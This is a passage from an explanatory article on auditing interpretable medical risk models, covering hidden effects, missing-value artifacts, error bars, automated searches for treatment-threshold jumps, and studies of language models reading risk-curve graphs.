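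The training procedure determines which version the auditor sees. Because an EBM cycles through the features, it tends to spread a shared effect across correlated ones. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the feature that reduces the error most, tends to assign the effect to the strongest feature and leave little or none to the others. Chang and colleagues tested this by building a greedy version of the EBM and applying it to COMPAS, a dataset that records whether 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. The ordinary EBM showed a clear effect of race and the greedy version showed little or none, although their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.743 and 0.745. An auditor who saw only the greedy model might conclude that race played no part, even though other features could have been carrying the same information.

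Greedy training also hurt some small groups. On census income data, the greedy model's log loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other". On COMPAS data, it was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them.

Spreading an effect also has a drawback, since two curves at −0.29 are easier to overlook than one at −0.58, so it helps to read the graphs of closely related features together. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model changes the curves of any other features correlated with it.

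### Effects that hide in pairwise terms

Pairwise terms add another way to divide up an effect, because a pairwise term can express anything that a single-feature curve for either of its features can. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one function of two yes-or-no features is written in four ways. All four versions make identical predictions, but the pairwise term looks like a rule that both features must be present in one version and like a rule that either is enough in another.

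An invented example shows how this could mislead an auditor. Suppose four groups of patients are equally common, and the asthma and age graphs are both flat. All the differences in risk are in a pairwise term, shown in the second column.

| Patients | Pairwise term before | Asthma after | Age after | Pairwise term after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma, under 65 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
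| Asthma, 65 or over | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| No asthma, under 65 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| No asthma, 65 or over | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The original pairwise term already averages zero, so centering does not help. Lengerich and colleagues instead use a procedure they call purification. It first takes the average of the pairwise term for each value of asthma, −0.2 with asthma and +0.2 without, and moves those averages to the asthma graph. It then does the same for age. In general, it repeats these steps until every row and column of the pairwise term averages zero. The pairwise term then contains only the pure interaction, which no single-feature curve could express. The last three columns add up to the original values, so no prediction has changed, but the asthma graph now shows a difference of 0.4 that it did not show before.

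The procedure is fast because each pass at least halves the amount left to move. EBM training fits the single-feature curves first, which also reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Lengerich and colleagues purified models trained on several real datasets, some effects changed enough to contradict their earlier interpretation.

The result depends on how common each combination of features is. If 90% of the asthmatic patients in the example were under 65, the pairwise term's average for asthma would be −0.36 instead of −0.2. Purifying the same model with records from two hospitals can therefore give two different asthma graphs. An auditor should use records from patients like those the model will make predictions for, as far as the hospital knows who they will be.

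### What the error bars mean

Bagging produces a separate curve for each random sample, and the spread of those curves roughly measures uncertainty. In the pneumonia model, the error bars extend one standard deviation above and below the average of the 100 curves. Wide bars often mean that few patients had values in that range. Agarwal and colleagues show the same information by drawing all the curves on top of each other and shading the background by the amount of data.

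Caruana and colleagues call theirs "pseudo-errorbars". They show how much the curve changes when the training sample changes, but bagging is known to underestimate the variance of complex models, so the bars may be too narrow. They also cannot reveal an error that every sample shares. If a spline smooths away a real jump in all 100 fits, the curves will agree and still be wrong.

Fang and colleagues offer a better-founded alternative to resampling. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree t to the current curve f, so that after b rounds

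f_b = f_(b−1) + λt_b

where λ is the learning rate. Their version takes a running average instead:

f_b = ((b−1)/b) f_(b−1) + (λ/b) t_b

Averaging shrinks the curves, which the simplest version of the method corrects by rescaling them at the end. Averaging also makes each point on a curve converge, after many rounds, to a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, with weights r₁, r₂, … that the software can calculate. If the outcomes have independent random noise with variance σ², the variance of that point is σ² Σrᵢ². This gives a confidence interval for every curve and a test of whether a feature matters, without retraining the model on new samples. Because the software works with bins, the time to calculate an interval does not grow with the number of patients.

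The mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that an auditor may not be able to make. The true relationship must be a sum of single-feature curves, without interactions or jumps like the one at 332. The outcome must also be numerical, with the same amount of random noise for everyone, which does not describe deaths and survivals.

Even a perfect confidence interval measures only how much the model would change if someone collected new data in the same way and trained it again, which is the question Fang and colleagues pose. In the invented hospital, new records would reflect the same treatment habits, so even a very narrow interval for the asthma effect would be centered on −0.58, not on +0.70, the effect under ordinary care.

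## Reading the graphs term by term

The 2015 pneumonia model has 56 graphs, 46 for single features and ten for pairs. Its test scores don't show which graphs might be dangerous, so someone who knows the disease has to look at each one and decide whether it makes sense.

### A procedure for the audit

Steps 2 and 3 below follow Caruana and colleagues' advice on presenting such a model to doctors. The other steps guard against hindsight.

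1. Before opening any graph, write down what an expert expects for each feature: the direction of its effect, its normal range, and whether doctors treat people with this condition differently. Also note who measures the feature, when, and what the records contain if nobody did. The entry for asthma might read "raises risk; hospitals may treat these patients more aggressively".
2. Show each curve with its error bars and a histogram of how many patients have each value. Add summary statistics, the term's importance to the model, and a note on how people measure the feature and what abnormal values mean. Use the same vertical scale for every curve, so that a tall curve always means a large effect. Plot yes-or-no features too, so that readers don't have to switch between graphs and weights.
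3. If there are fewer than about 50 terms, show them in the groups that experts are used to. For pneumonia these are patient history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. If there are many more, sort them by importance.
4. Compare each curve with the written expectation. For every difference, record where it occurs, its size in log-odds, how many patients have those values, and whether a flat line would fit inside the error bars.
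5. List the possible causes of each difference, and leave the model alone until someone has checked them.

The first step matters because people are good at explaining a curve once they have seen it. The Pittsburgh doctors offered a plausible reason for the asthma rule when the researchers showed it to them. Their explanation may well have been right, but a reader who can explain every curve this way will never flag a curve as suspect.

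The written expectation should describe the feature's effect when the model's other features stay the same, since that is what a term shows. For example, low blood oxygen may be normal for someone with chronic lung disease but an emergency for someone else. A model that includes blood oxygen could therefore have a negative term for chronic lung disease even if doctors treated everyone alike.

Caruana and colleagues suggest three measures of a term's importance: how much the AUC drops without the term, how well the term predicts on its own, and the largest contribution it makes for any patient. They found that a combination works well. For an audit, the third measure deserves extra weight because the term for a rare condition can greatly change the predictions for the few patients who have it and still barely affect the AUC.

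### Conditions that appear to protect patients

The easiest fault to recognize is a wrong sign, where a condition that experts consider dangerous lowers the predicted risk. The pneumonia model has three such terms: asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Cancer raises the predicted risk considerably, as a doctor would expect.

A term that lowers the predicted risk for a serious condition suggests that these patients received better or earlier care than others. Caruana and colleagues suspect this for chronic lung disease and chest pain but did not test it. They would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. The finding is still useful because plotting the terms revealed two patterns that the Pittsburgh project had not recognized in the 1990s.

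A wrong sign is harder to recognize in a pairwise term. In the pneumonia model's term for age and cancer, the added risk is highest for the youngest cancer patients and declines with age, while for patients without cancer it rises with age. Caruana and colleagues attribute the decline to the difference between childhood and adult cancers, since a young adult with cancer may have had it since childhood without being cured. Someone who expected risk to rise with age in both groups might instead flag the decline as a fault.

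### Jumps and reversals

Bodies age gradually, so a sudden jump in risk at a particular age suggests a human rule or habit that starts there. The model's age curve is flat at about −0.27 from age 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. All else equal, the predicted odds of death are therefore about 1.9 times as high at 86 as at 45. The curve has two small jumps, at 67 and 86.

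The error bars around 67 are fairly narrow, so the jump there is probably a real pattern in the records. Caruana and colleagues suggest that it reflects retirement at around 65, which may change how active people are, what health insurance they have and how early they seek care. This is only a guess, and it would lead us to expect the jump two years earlier. The error bars are wider at 86. The jump there may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it may be an artifact of the model.

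Caruana and colleagues propose training the model on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists. If it disappears, it was probably noise, but if it persists, the auditor still doesn't know whether it comes from the disease or from the care. Training a GAM on the same data with a different algorithm can also show whether the jump is an artifact.

A reversal is a stretch where risk falls when an expert would expect it to keep rising, or the other way around. The age curve drops above 100, but very few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars from 90 to 106 are wide enough that the true risk could be constant. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably mild overfitting, where the model fits random noise, but they also mention that people who live that long may be unusually robust. The curve for the number of other diseases flattens or dips before rising steeply above six,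 but its error bars are also consistent with a fairly flat risk from three to eight.

Another reversal appears in the curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) trained another additive model on the pneumonia data, and its predicted risk falls once creatinine exceeds about 5 and again above about 10.4. These drops could be noise, since few patients have such high levels, or they could reflect the aggressive care that such levels trigger. Wide error bars make noise more likely, but they don't rule out an effect of treatment, because extreme values tend to be both rare and alarming to doctors. Software can test every curve for jumps and reversals, but someone still has to work out their cause.

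### Values that nobody measured

Blood urea nitrogen (BUN) is another measure of waste in the blood. A normal level is 10 to 20, and levels above 30 can mean kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. Most patients in the pneumonia data have a BUN of 0, because the records contain a 0 whenever BUN was unmeasured or assumed normal. The model lowers its predicted risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues conclude that doctors usually did not order the test for patients who looked healthy.

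Heart rate is a more extreme case. The records list it as 0 for 91% of patients, and the curve shows high risk at rates of 10 to 30 and 125 to 200. Between 40 and 120 the curve hardly changes, because no patient has a recorded rate in that range. Apparently, whoever prepared the data treated all those rates as normal and entered 0. If a hospital with automatic monitors used this model, most of its patients would have heart rates that never appeared in the training data. The model's predictions for them would depend on how the algorithm fills gaps in the data. Caruana and colleagues write that it isn't clear what risk the model should predict in that range.

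A missing heart rate recorded as 0 is easy to spot because no living patient has that value, but filling in missing values with the average hides them among real measurements. This caused the drop in risk at 332 in the curve for lung function in the MIMIC-II intensive-care data. A narrow dip in the curve with a tall spike in the histogram at the same value is a strong sign of filled-in values. The dip is also a problem for patients whose measured value is 332, because the model assigns them the same low risk as patients who didn't seem to need the test.

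A modeler can avoid this by giving missing values their own bin. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, did this for a model of deaths in intensive care and plotted the bin separately from the curve. Together with some other changes to the data, this moved the AUC only from 0.851 to 0.852.

A separate bin makes the effect visible but does not remove it. The decision to order a test is itself informative. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how well 272 laboratory tests predicted whether patients would be alive about three years later, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order alone was associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test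 were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, which included routine checkup tests such as cholesterol.

The timing of a test can matter more than its result. The table shows survival among patients who had a white blood cell count, a common test for signs of infection.

| Result | When the test took place | Three-year survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
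| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

The hour has no effect on anyone's health. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them.

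When patients had taken the same test twice, its timing predicted survival better than its results for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped, including BUN. When the models used a single test, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests, and the hour of the day was the best for 104. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models with little other information about the patients. A model that also included diagnoses would probably rely less on timing. Some blood levels also vary naturally over the day.

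An auditor mainly needs to know whether the model will make its prediction before or after doctors choose the tests. Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia model when patients arrive, before anyone has taken blood. Every patient then has a recorded BUN of 0, and the model lowers the predicted risk for all of them, including those whose kidneys are failing. In the training data, a 0 usually meant that a doctor had seen no need for the test, but here it would only mean that nobody had ordered it yet.

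Excluding patients with missing values does not solve the problem, because sicker patients have more complete records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients by the class that anesthesiologists assign for overall health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. Filling in missing values with more sophisticated methods may not remove the problem completely either. The cancer model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* estimates missing blood results with a neural network, but some information about which tests doctors ordered still reaches its predictions.

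### When there are thousands of terms

Nobody can read every graph in a very large model. Caruana and colleagues' second model had 4,456 terms. It predicted which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, including test results, medications, earlier hospital visits and summaries of doctors' notes.

They looked at individual patients instead, and sorted the terms by how much each one raised or lowered that patient's risk. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter much for any one patient. The table shows the six terms that raised the risk most for each of two patients. Both had a predicted probability of readmission above 92%, compared with an average readmission rate of 8.9%.

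| Patient 1 | Log-odds | Patient 2 | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 inpatient visits ever | +0.31 | Prednisone (steroid) | +0.33 |
| 19 in the last 12 months | +0.30 | Etoposide (cancer drug) | +0.31 |
| 10 in the last 6 months | +0.28 | Mesna (given with chemotherapy) | +0.25 |
| 4 in the last 3 months | +0.21 | Doxorubicin (cancer drug) | +0.25 |
| Amoxicillin (antibiotic) | +0.20 | Dexamethasone (steroid) | +0.21 |
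| Verapamil (heart drug) | +0.19 | Ondansetron (for nausea) | +0.18 |

A doctor can tell from the list that the second patient is receiving aggressive chemotherapy, probably for a cancer that isn't responding well. The drugs did not necessarily cause the risk. Together the six terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, only about a third of the difference between this patient and the average, and multiply the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Four of the first patient's terms describe nearly the same fact, so an auditor should add them up (+1.11) before judging how much the model relies on past admissions.

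A list of the terms that raise predicted risk most would not include a fault like the asthma term, because that term lowers it. An auditor looking for predictions that are wrongly low should therefore read the most negative terms first, and should choose patients who have serious conditions but low predicted risk. Even then, the auditor will only find faults that affect the patients they examine.

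The readmission model has some curves of this kind. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many of these patients are on dialysis and see doctors once or twice a week. Their low risk may therefore depend on continuing those visits. Newborns up to two months old also have a slightly reduced risk (−0.04), partly because hospitals don't discharge babies who seem likely to need readmission. A hospital that used the model to decide which babies to discharge would be relying on a low risk that its own careful discharge decisions had helped produce.

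### How well doctors read the graphs

All of this assumes that readers understand the graphs and notice what is wrong with them. Hegselmann and colleagues tested understanding with twelve doctors from the intensive-care and anesthesia department of a German university hospital. The doctors watched a ten-minute introductory video and then studied eight graphs from the model of deaths in intensive care. The researchers had chosen four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

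The doctors read individual values correctly 91% of the time. They also judged whether statements about the graphs were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30, and got 83% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. They typically rated themselves "certain" of their answers, which suggests that some of them overestimated how well they understood the graphs.

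The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each graph in the model, and their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left room for interpretation. Some doctors kept most graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. If a hospital asks one doctor to approve a model, the decision will therefore probably depend on that doctor's personal standard. Agreeing on written criteria beforehand might help, but the study did not test this.

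The doctors complained about curves that fluctuated, bins too narrow to see, odd behavior at extreme values, and pairwise graphs with only faint patterns. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) also notes that additive models can produce plots ranging from smooth curves to steps, and that some may be harder to interpret than others. The researchers had left histograms and error bars out of the doctors' graphs for simplicity, so the doctors could not tell where the data was thin. The researchers did have histograms, and after studying the graphs they removed 157 implausible measurements from the data.

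### Language models as readers

Large language models can read the graphs as text. Bordt and colleagues converted each curve into a list of intervals and values and gave the lists to GPT-4 one at a time, since the whole pneumonia model was too long to process at once. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognized 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. The older GPT-3.5 got 3, 2 and 9 right on the same tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for anything surprising in the creatinine curve, it identified the two drops and suggested both sparse data and aggressive care as causes. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

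A language model might also ignore the graph and repeat facts about the subject from its training data. To test this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 described the altered graph correctly and called it counterintuitive. These are a few examples with models from 2023, and the researchers did not measure how often GPT-4 missed a fault or reported one that wasn't there.

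Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured both with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models on the first 11,749 patients to join a large stroke trial and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing. They then made three copies of each model, each with one planted flaw: a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a known risk factor that pointed the wrong way, or an implausible step in a curve. Astra could only send invented patients to a model and get predictions back. It saw no graphs, and nobody told it that some of the models had planted flaws. Each audit took about 16 minutes.

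Astra audited each flawed copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. The flaws were fairly large. For instance, the affected groups had their log-odds lowered by 1, which cuts the odds of a bad outcome by almost two-thirds. Subtler flaws might be harder to find.

Astra also reported many other problems, about 11 per audit. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test Liu and Yang had set in advance, although they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described real steps in the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. An auditor who uses a language model this way should expect to spend time verifying its reports.

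Liu and Yang also asked Astra for relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect. It listed 601 from the eight unaltered models, but only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later. Of random pairs of features, 6% held up, as did 28% of a shorter list of the strongest candidates from an ordinary statistical scan. When the researchers kept only the relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the scan's held up. Such checks remove patterns that a model has learned from noise, but the asthma pattern would pass them.

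## Searching for traces of treatment automatically

When doctors start a treatment at a fixed value of some measurement, the risk curve can jump or reverse near that value. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) developed software that searches every curve of an additive model for these two shapes, so auditors don't have to find them by eye. They hoped it would show where a model's predictions depend on past care and which patients might benefit from earlier treatment. Recommending earlier treatment requires much stronger evidence than flagging a suspicious curve.

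### How a treatment threshold changes a curve

Medical guidelines often use round numbers because they are easy to remember. For example, APACHE II and SOFA, two scores of how ill an intensive-care patient is, both have a creatinine cutoff of 3.5 mg/dL. The body has no such cutoff, so Lengerich and colleagues assume that untreated risk rises smoothly. Treated patients have a different risk curve, and the best point to start treatment is where the two curves cross. If doctors start treatment at a higher value, patients between the crossing point and that value face a risk that treatment could have reduced.

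The researchers simulated eight cases by combining four kinds of treatment benefit with two kinds of adherence to the treatment threshold. Treatment could flatten risk, limit it, lower the measured substance, or provide a constant benefit. Doctors either followed the threshold strictly or used it as a loose guide.

The table shows an invented example with two of those benefits. Untreated risk is 4% multiplied by the level of a blood marker. One treatment sets risk at 12% for everyone who receives it, and the other lowers risk by 8 percentage points. The guideline threshold for treatment is a marker level of 5. Strict doctors treat everyone at or above that level and nobody below it. When doctors follow the guideline loosely, the share of patients they treat rises steadily from 0% at level 3 to 100% at level 7.

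| Marker level | Untreated risk | Flattened, strict | Flattened, loose | Constant benefit, strict | Constant benefit, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 4.0 | 16% | 16% | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| 4.9 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 19.6% | 15.8% |
| 5.0 | 20% | 12% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| 6.0 | 24% | 12% | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| 7.0 | 28% | 12% | 12% | 20% | 20% |

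Strict adherence causes a sudden drop at 5 with either treatment. When adherence is loose and the treatment flattens risk, the curve rises to 16% and then falls back to 12%, so the sickest patients look safer than those in the middle. The best threshold for this treatment is 3, where untreated risk reaches 12%.

Lengerich and colleagues sort the artifacts in their simulations into jumps and reversals, but the last column has neither. The treatment prevents 8 deaths for every 100 patients who receive it, yet observed risk still rises all the way, only less steeply. An auditor therefore can't conclude from an ordinary-looking curve that treatment didn't affect it.

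### Testing for a jump

Lengerich and colleagues fit a bagged EBM with 100 random ("bootstrap") samples. Since its curves consist of steps, the software has to decide which steps are real jumps. At each step, it makes a copy of the curve and replaces the step with a straight line between the values on either side. It then compares how well the two versions explain the recorded outcomes:

T = log P(outcomes | stepped curve) − log P(outcomes | straightened curve)

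Suppose 1,000 patients have values just below a step and 196 of them die, while 1,000 have values just above it and 120 die. The stepped curve predicts death rates of 19.6% and 12%. The straightened curve changes more gradually and might predict about 17.7% and 13.9%. T is then 2.8, so the outcomes are about 16 times as likely under the stepped curve as under the straightened one. With 100 patients on each side and the same death rates, they would be only 1.3 times as likely. Repeating the calculation across the bootstrap samples gives a confidence interval for T.

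The paper also includes a simplified formula, which adds or subtracts the difference in log-odds between the two curves depending on each patient's outcome. In a logistic model, this does not equal T, because the log-likelihood of each outcome also depends on the patient's total predicted risk. If deaths count as +1 and survivals as −1, the simplified formula gives 52 in the example instead of 2.8. Anyone who rebuilds the test should calculate the two likelihoods directly.

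The test is biased toward finding jumps if it uses the training records. The algorithm fitted the stepped curve to those records, but the straightened version isn't fitted to any data, so T will tend to be positive even where the true risk is smooth. Testing on held-out records would be fairer, but the methods section doesn't mention it. Tree-based models can also produce false jumps, as Chang and colleagues showed with outcomes generated from a smooth curve.

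Making many comparisons also increases the number of false alarms. If the software tests 200 steps on each of 20 curves, it makes 4,000 comparisons, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 200 false alarms. The methods section describes no correction for this. The software relies on bootstrap intervals, which Fang and colleagues consider "only heuristically justified" for EBMs.

A jump can also be real in the data but unrelated to a treatment threshold, like the drop in the MIMIC-II lung-function curve where someone filled in missing values with the average. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, wrote a program that looks for unusually sharp spikes at a feature's average value, and it found them in 4 of the 13 numerical features in that dataset. More advanced ways of filling in missing values did not solve the problem. Two that estimate each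 missing value from the patient's other measurements added many small spikes to the urea curve. The program could miss these spikes because they need not be at the average.

Rounding measurements can cause a similar problem. *Birthweight*, a study of newborns in Bangladesh, Nepal and Tanzania, found that 36% of weights from analogue scales fell on certain round numbers, compared with 15.7% from digital scales. Rounding was more common on night shifts. If hospital staff round blood pressure more often at night, when patients tend to be sicker, those recorded at exactly 80 could differ from those at 79 or 81 even if no treatment starts at 80.

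### Testing for a reversal

To find reversals, the software calculates the slope of the curve around each step and keeps only its sign, ignoring slopes of zero. (The printed formula seems to have a misprint, since it subtracts 1 from a curve value where it should use the previous value.) The software then applies changepoint detection, a method for finding where a sequence starts to behave differently. In the sequence + + + + − − −, the likely changepoint is after the fourth sign. The bootstrap again provides confidence intervals.

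Using only signs makes a long, gentle decline count as much as a steep one, so an auditor still has to check the size of the decline and how many patients it affects.

Lengerich and colleagues search only for places where risk rises and then falls as a measurement increases. Many measurements have a healthy range in the middle with danger on both sides, so a curve that falls and then rises is usually normal. This rule assumes that untreated risk has no peak in the middle. The assumption fails if patients with extreme values have a different and milder illness, or if the measurement also reflects something protective.

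The way people record data can also create a peak. In the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve, Chen and colleagues found the lowest risk at 0, the code for a missing value. Risk therefore rises from 0 to the dangerously slow rates and then falls, which could trigger the test.

Correlated features can also produce a reversal. For example, if the model learns too steep a curve for blood urea nitrogen (BUN), it can compensate with a falling curve for creatinine.

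### Patterns in the pneumonia data

Lengerich and colleagues first looked at the larger pneumonia dataset from the Pittsburgh project, using information that hospitals collected in each patient's first 48 hours. Some measurements may therefore have been taken after treatment began.

The risk associated with BUN rises quickly between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stays level until 80. The change near 40 is sharper for men, while women's risk rises continuously from 30 to 50. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors followed a threshold more strictly for men. Risk also jumps when systolic blood pressure drops below 80. The creatinine curve falls above 5 mg/dL, as it did in Bordt and colleagues' model of the same data.

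They also report the size of the patterns that Caruana and colleagues found in the same data in 2015. After adjustment for the other features, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma, and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. A 20% reduction in the odds turns a 10% risk into about 8.2%. Lengerich and colleagues say the results do not depend on the type of model. But because both studies used this dataset, the results do not show that the patterns exist elsewhere.

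Neither test could have found these three patterns, because a yes-or-no feature has only two values and therefore no curve that could jump at a threshold or turn down. Automatic searches for jumps and reversals would have missed the asthma problem, so someone still has to compare the sign of each yes-or-no term with what doctors expect.

### Patterns in three decades of intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues then compared three versions of the MIMIC dataset, all from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-II contains 24,509 hospitalizations, MIMIC-III 27,349 and MIMIC-IV 76,540. The researchers say the data span three decades, though they date the oldest curves to the early 2000s and the newest to the 2010s.

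| Feature | Shape of the risk curve | Change over time | Treatment that rises with it in MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BUN | Rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then stays level to 100 | Much weaker in newer data | None reported |
| Age | Jumps up at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains | None reported |
| Sodium | Falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three versions | Water and electrolyte replacement |
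| Creatinine | In MIMIC-IV, highest at 3–5 mg/dL and lower above that | Stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III | Continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis |

The sodium result is the most stable. A normal level is 135 to 145, and predicted risk rises on both sides of that range, as a doctor would expect. But patients above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. If a hospital used such a model to decide who needs fluids most urgently, it could give a lower priority to the patients with the most severe imbalance. If those patients need treatment, this is dangerous whatever caused the reversal.

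Lengerich and colleagues plausibly attribute the weaker effects of BUN and age to better care, but the hospital's patients and record-keeping may also have changed. The researchers used the features available in at least two of the three versions, so the models may not all have adjusted for the same ones. Because all three versions come from one hospital, a pattern that appears in all of them could still reflect local practice. The creatinine reversal has broader support, since it also appears in the pneumonia data from 78 hospitals.

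### Does an odd curve show that care could be better?

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that if treatment lowers risk for the sickest patients, it could also help moderately ill patients. For creatinine, this means using continuous dialysis more widely at lower creatinine levels. The argument holds only if treatment caused the fall in risk, would also work for less ill patients, and would do them more good than harm.

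The treatment records support the claim about cause, because extra fluids and dialysis become more common near the values where the curves turn down. But the match is imperfect. Continuous dialysis use rises sharply at creatinine levels of both 3 and 6, while risk is highest between 3 and 5. If the treatment that begins at 3 were very effective, risk should start to fall there. Matching two curves also doesn't show that the patients who received dialysis were the ones who survived. Showing that would require comparing similar patients with and without dialysis.

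Several of the jumps are in the opposite direction from what effective treatment alone would produce. In the simulations, strict use of a threshold that is too high causes risk to drop where treatment begins. But in the pneumonia data, risk jumps up when blood pressure falls below 80, and in MIMIC it jumps up at certain ages. An upward jump could occur if treatment harms patients near the threshold, or if doctors give less intensive care to people over 80. It could also come from the illness itself, since very low blood pressure can mean that the circulation is failing. The right change in care, if any, depends on which explanation is correct.

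The creatinine curve also has a plausible explanation other than treatment. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* studied people with sudden kidney injury who received dialysis. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those whose creatinine was below 4 mg/dL before dialysis died, compared with 21.9% of those at or above 4. After adjustment for age, liver disease and other factors, the odds of death were still 1.77 times as high in the low-creatinine group. Since everyone in the study received dialysis, a higher rate of dialysis among patients with high creatinine cannot explain the difference.

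Muscle might explain part of it. Muscles produce creatinine, so a low level can mean either that the kidneys work well or that the patient has little muscle left. *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients* followed 2,200 people on continuous dialysis and found that those with more muscle for their body size were less likely to die. In *Changes in pre‐haemodialysis serum creatinine levels over 2 years and long‐term survival*, people on long-term dialysis whose creatinine rose by at least 1 mg/dL over two years died less often than those whose levels stayed stable, and those whose levels fell by that much died more often.

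Excess fluid can lower creatinine by diluting it. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality* corrected for this dilution in data from a randomized trial. Mortality was higher among patients who started continuous filtration with an adjusted creatinine below 361 μmol/L (about 4.1 mg/dL). The difference remained after adjusting for age, weight and race, which are rough indicators of muscle mass. The researchers concluded that either low muscle mass or starting treatment at an earlier stage of kidney injury could be associated with higher mortality.

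Doctors may start dialysis at a low creatinine because the patient has some other emergency. Those patients would have been sicker from the beginning, so these studies do not show that early dialysis is harmful. But they do show that risk can fall as creatinine rises even without a treatment threshold. The recommendation to use dialysis more widely therefore needs a trial that randomly assigns when patients start.

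The sodium result has a similar problem. Someone with a level of 160 may have a different illness from someone at 148. They may simply be dehydrated, for example, which could be easier to correct. Doctors gave more fluids above 150, which fits the researchers' explanation, but this would also happen if doctors gave fluids to everyone with high sodium and the fluids made little difference to survival.

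Even a jump that treatment did cause provides limited information. Researchers have long used treatment cutoffs to estimate effects, a method called regression discontinuity. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) explains that the method uses a known cutoff and that patients' characteristics must not change abruptly there. *Antenatal corticosteroid administration and early school age child development* applied the method in British Columbia to steroids for women at risk of early birth, which guidelines recommended only before 34 weeks of pregnancy. The study also checked whether the method could reproduce the benefits to newborns that randomized trials had found.

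Lengerich and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from an unexplained jump to a possible cutoff, so their search can suggest where to do such a study but can't replace it. The size of a jump also estimates the treatment's effect for patients near the cutoff only. In the invented example, risk drops from about 20% to 12% at level 5 with either treatment. The flattening treatment would lower a patient's risk by 4 percentage points at level 4 and not at all at level 3, while the constant treatment would lower it by 8 points at both. The drop at level 5 doesn't show which treatment the doctors are using, so it can't show how far to lower the threshold.

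Lengerich and colleagues define the best threshold as the one that minimizes risk, and leave costs and benefits to future work. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019) argues that there is usually no universally optimal threshold, because a suitable one depends on the clinical context and the consequences of the decisions that follow. For example, a hospital with few dialysis machines could reasonably start treatment later than one with many, even if both had the same risk curves.

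The researchers have become more cautious. In its abstract, their first preprint, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), stated that round-number thresholds "produce statistically sub-optimal decisions". The 2025 paper describes the curves as signs of *potentially* suboptimal treatment and says that establishing definitive causal links will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

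As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique. Other researchers could attempt one, since the MIMIC data are available through a public research platform and Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022) released the code for both searches in *Death by Round Numbers*. A useful first test would be to run the code on data whose risk curves are known to be smooth and count the false alarms.

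## Finding out why a suspicious pattern is there

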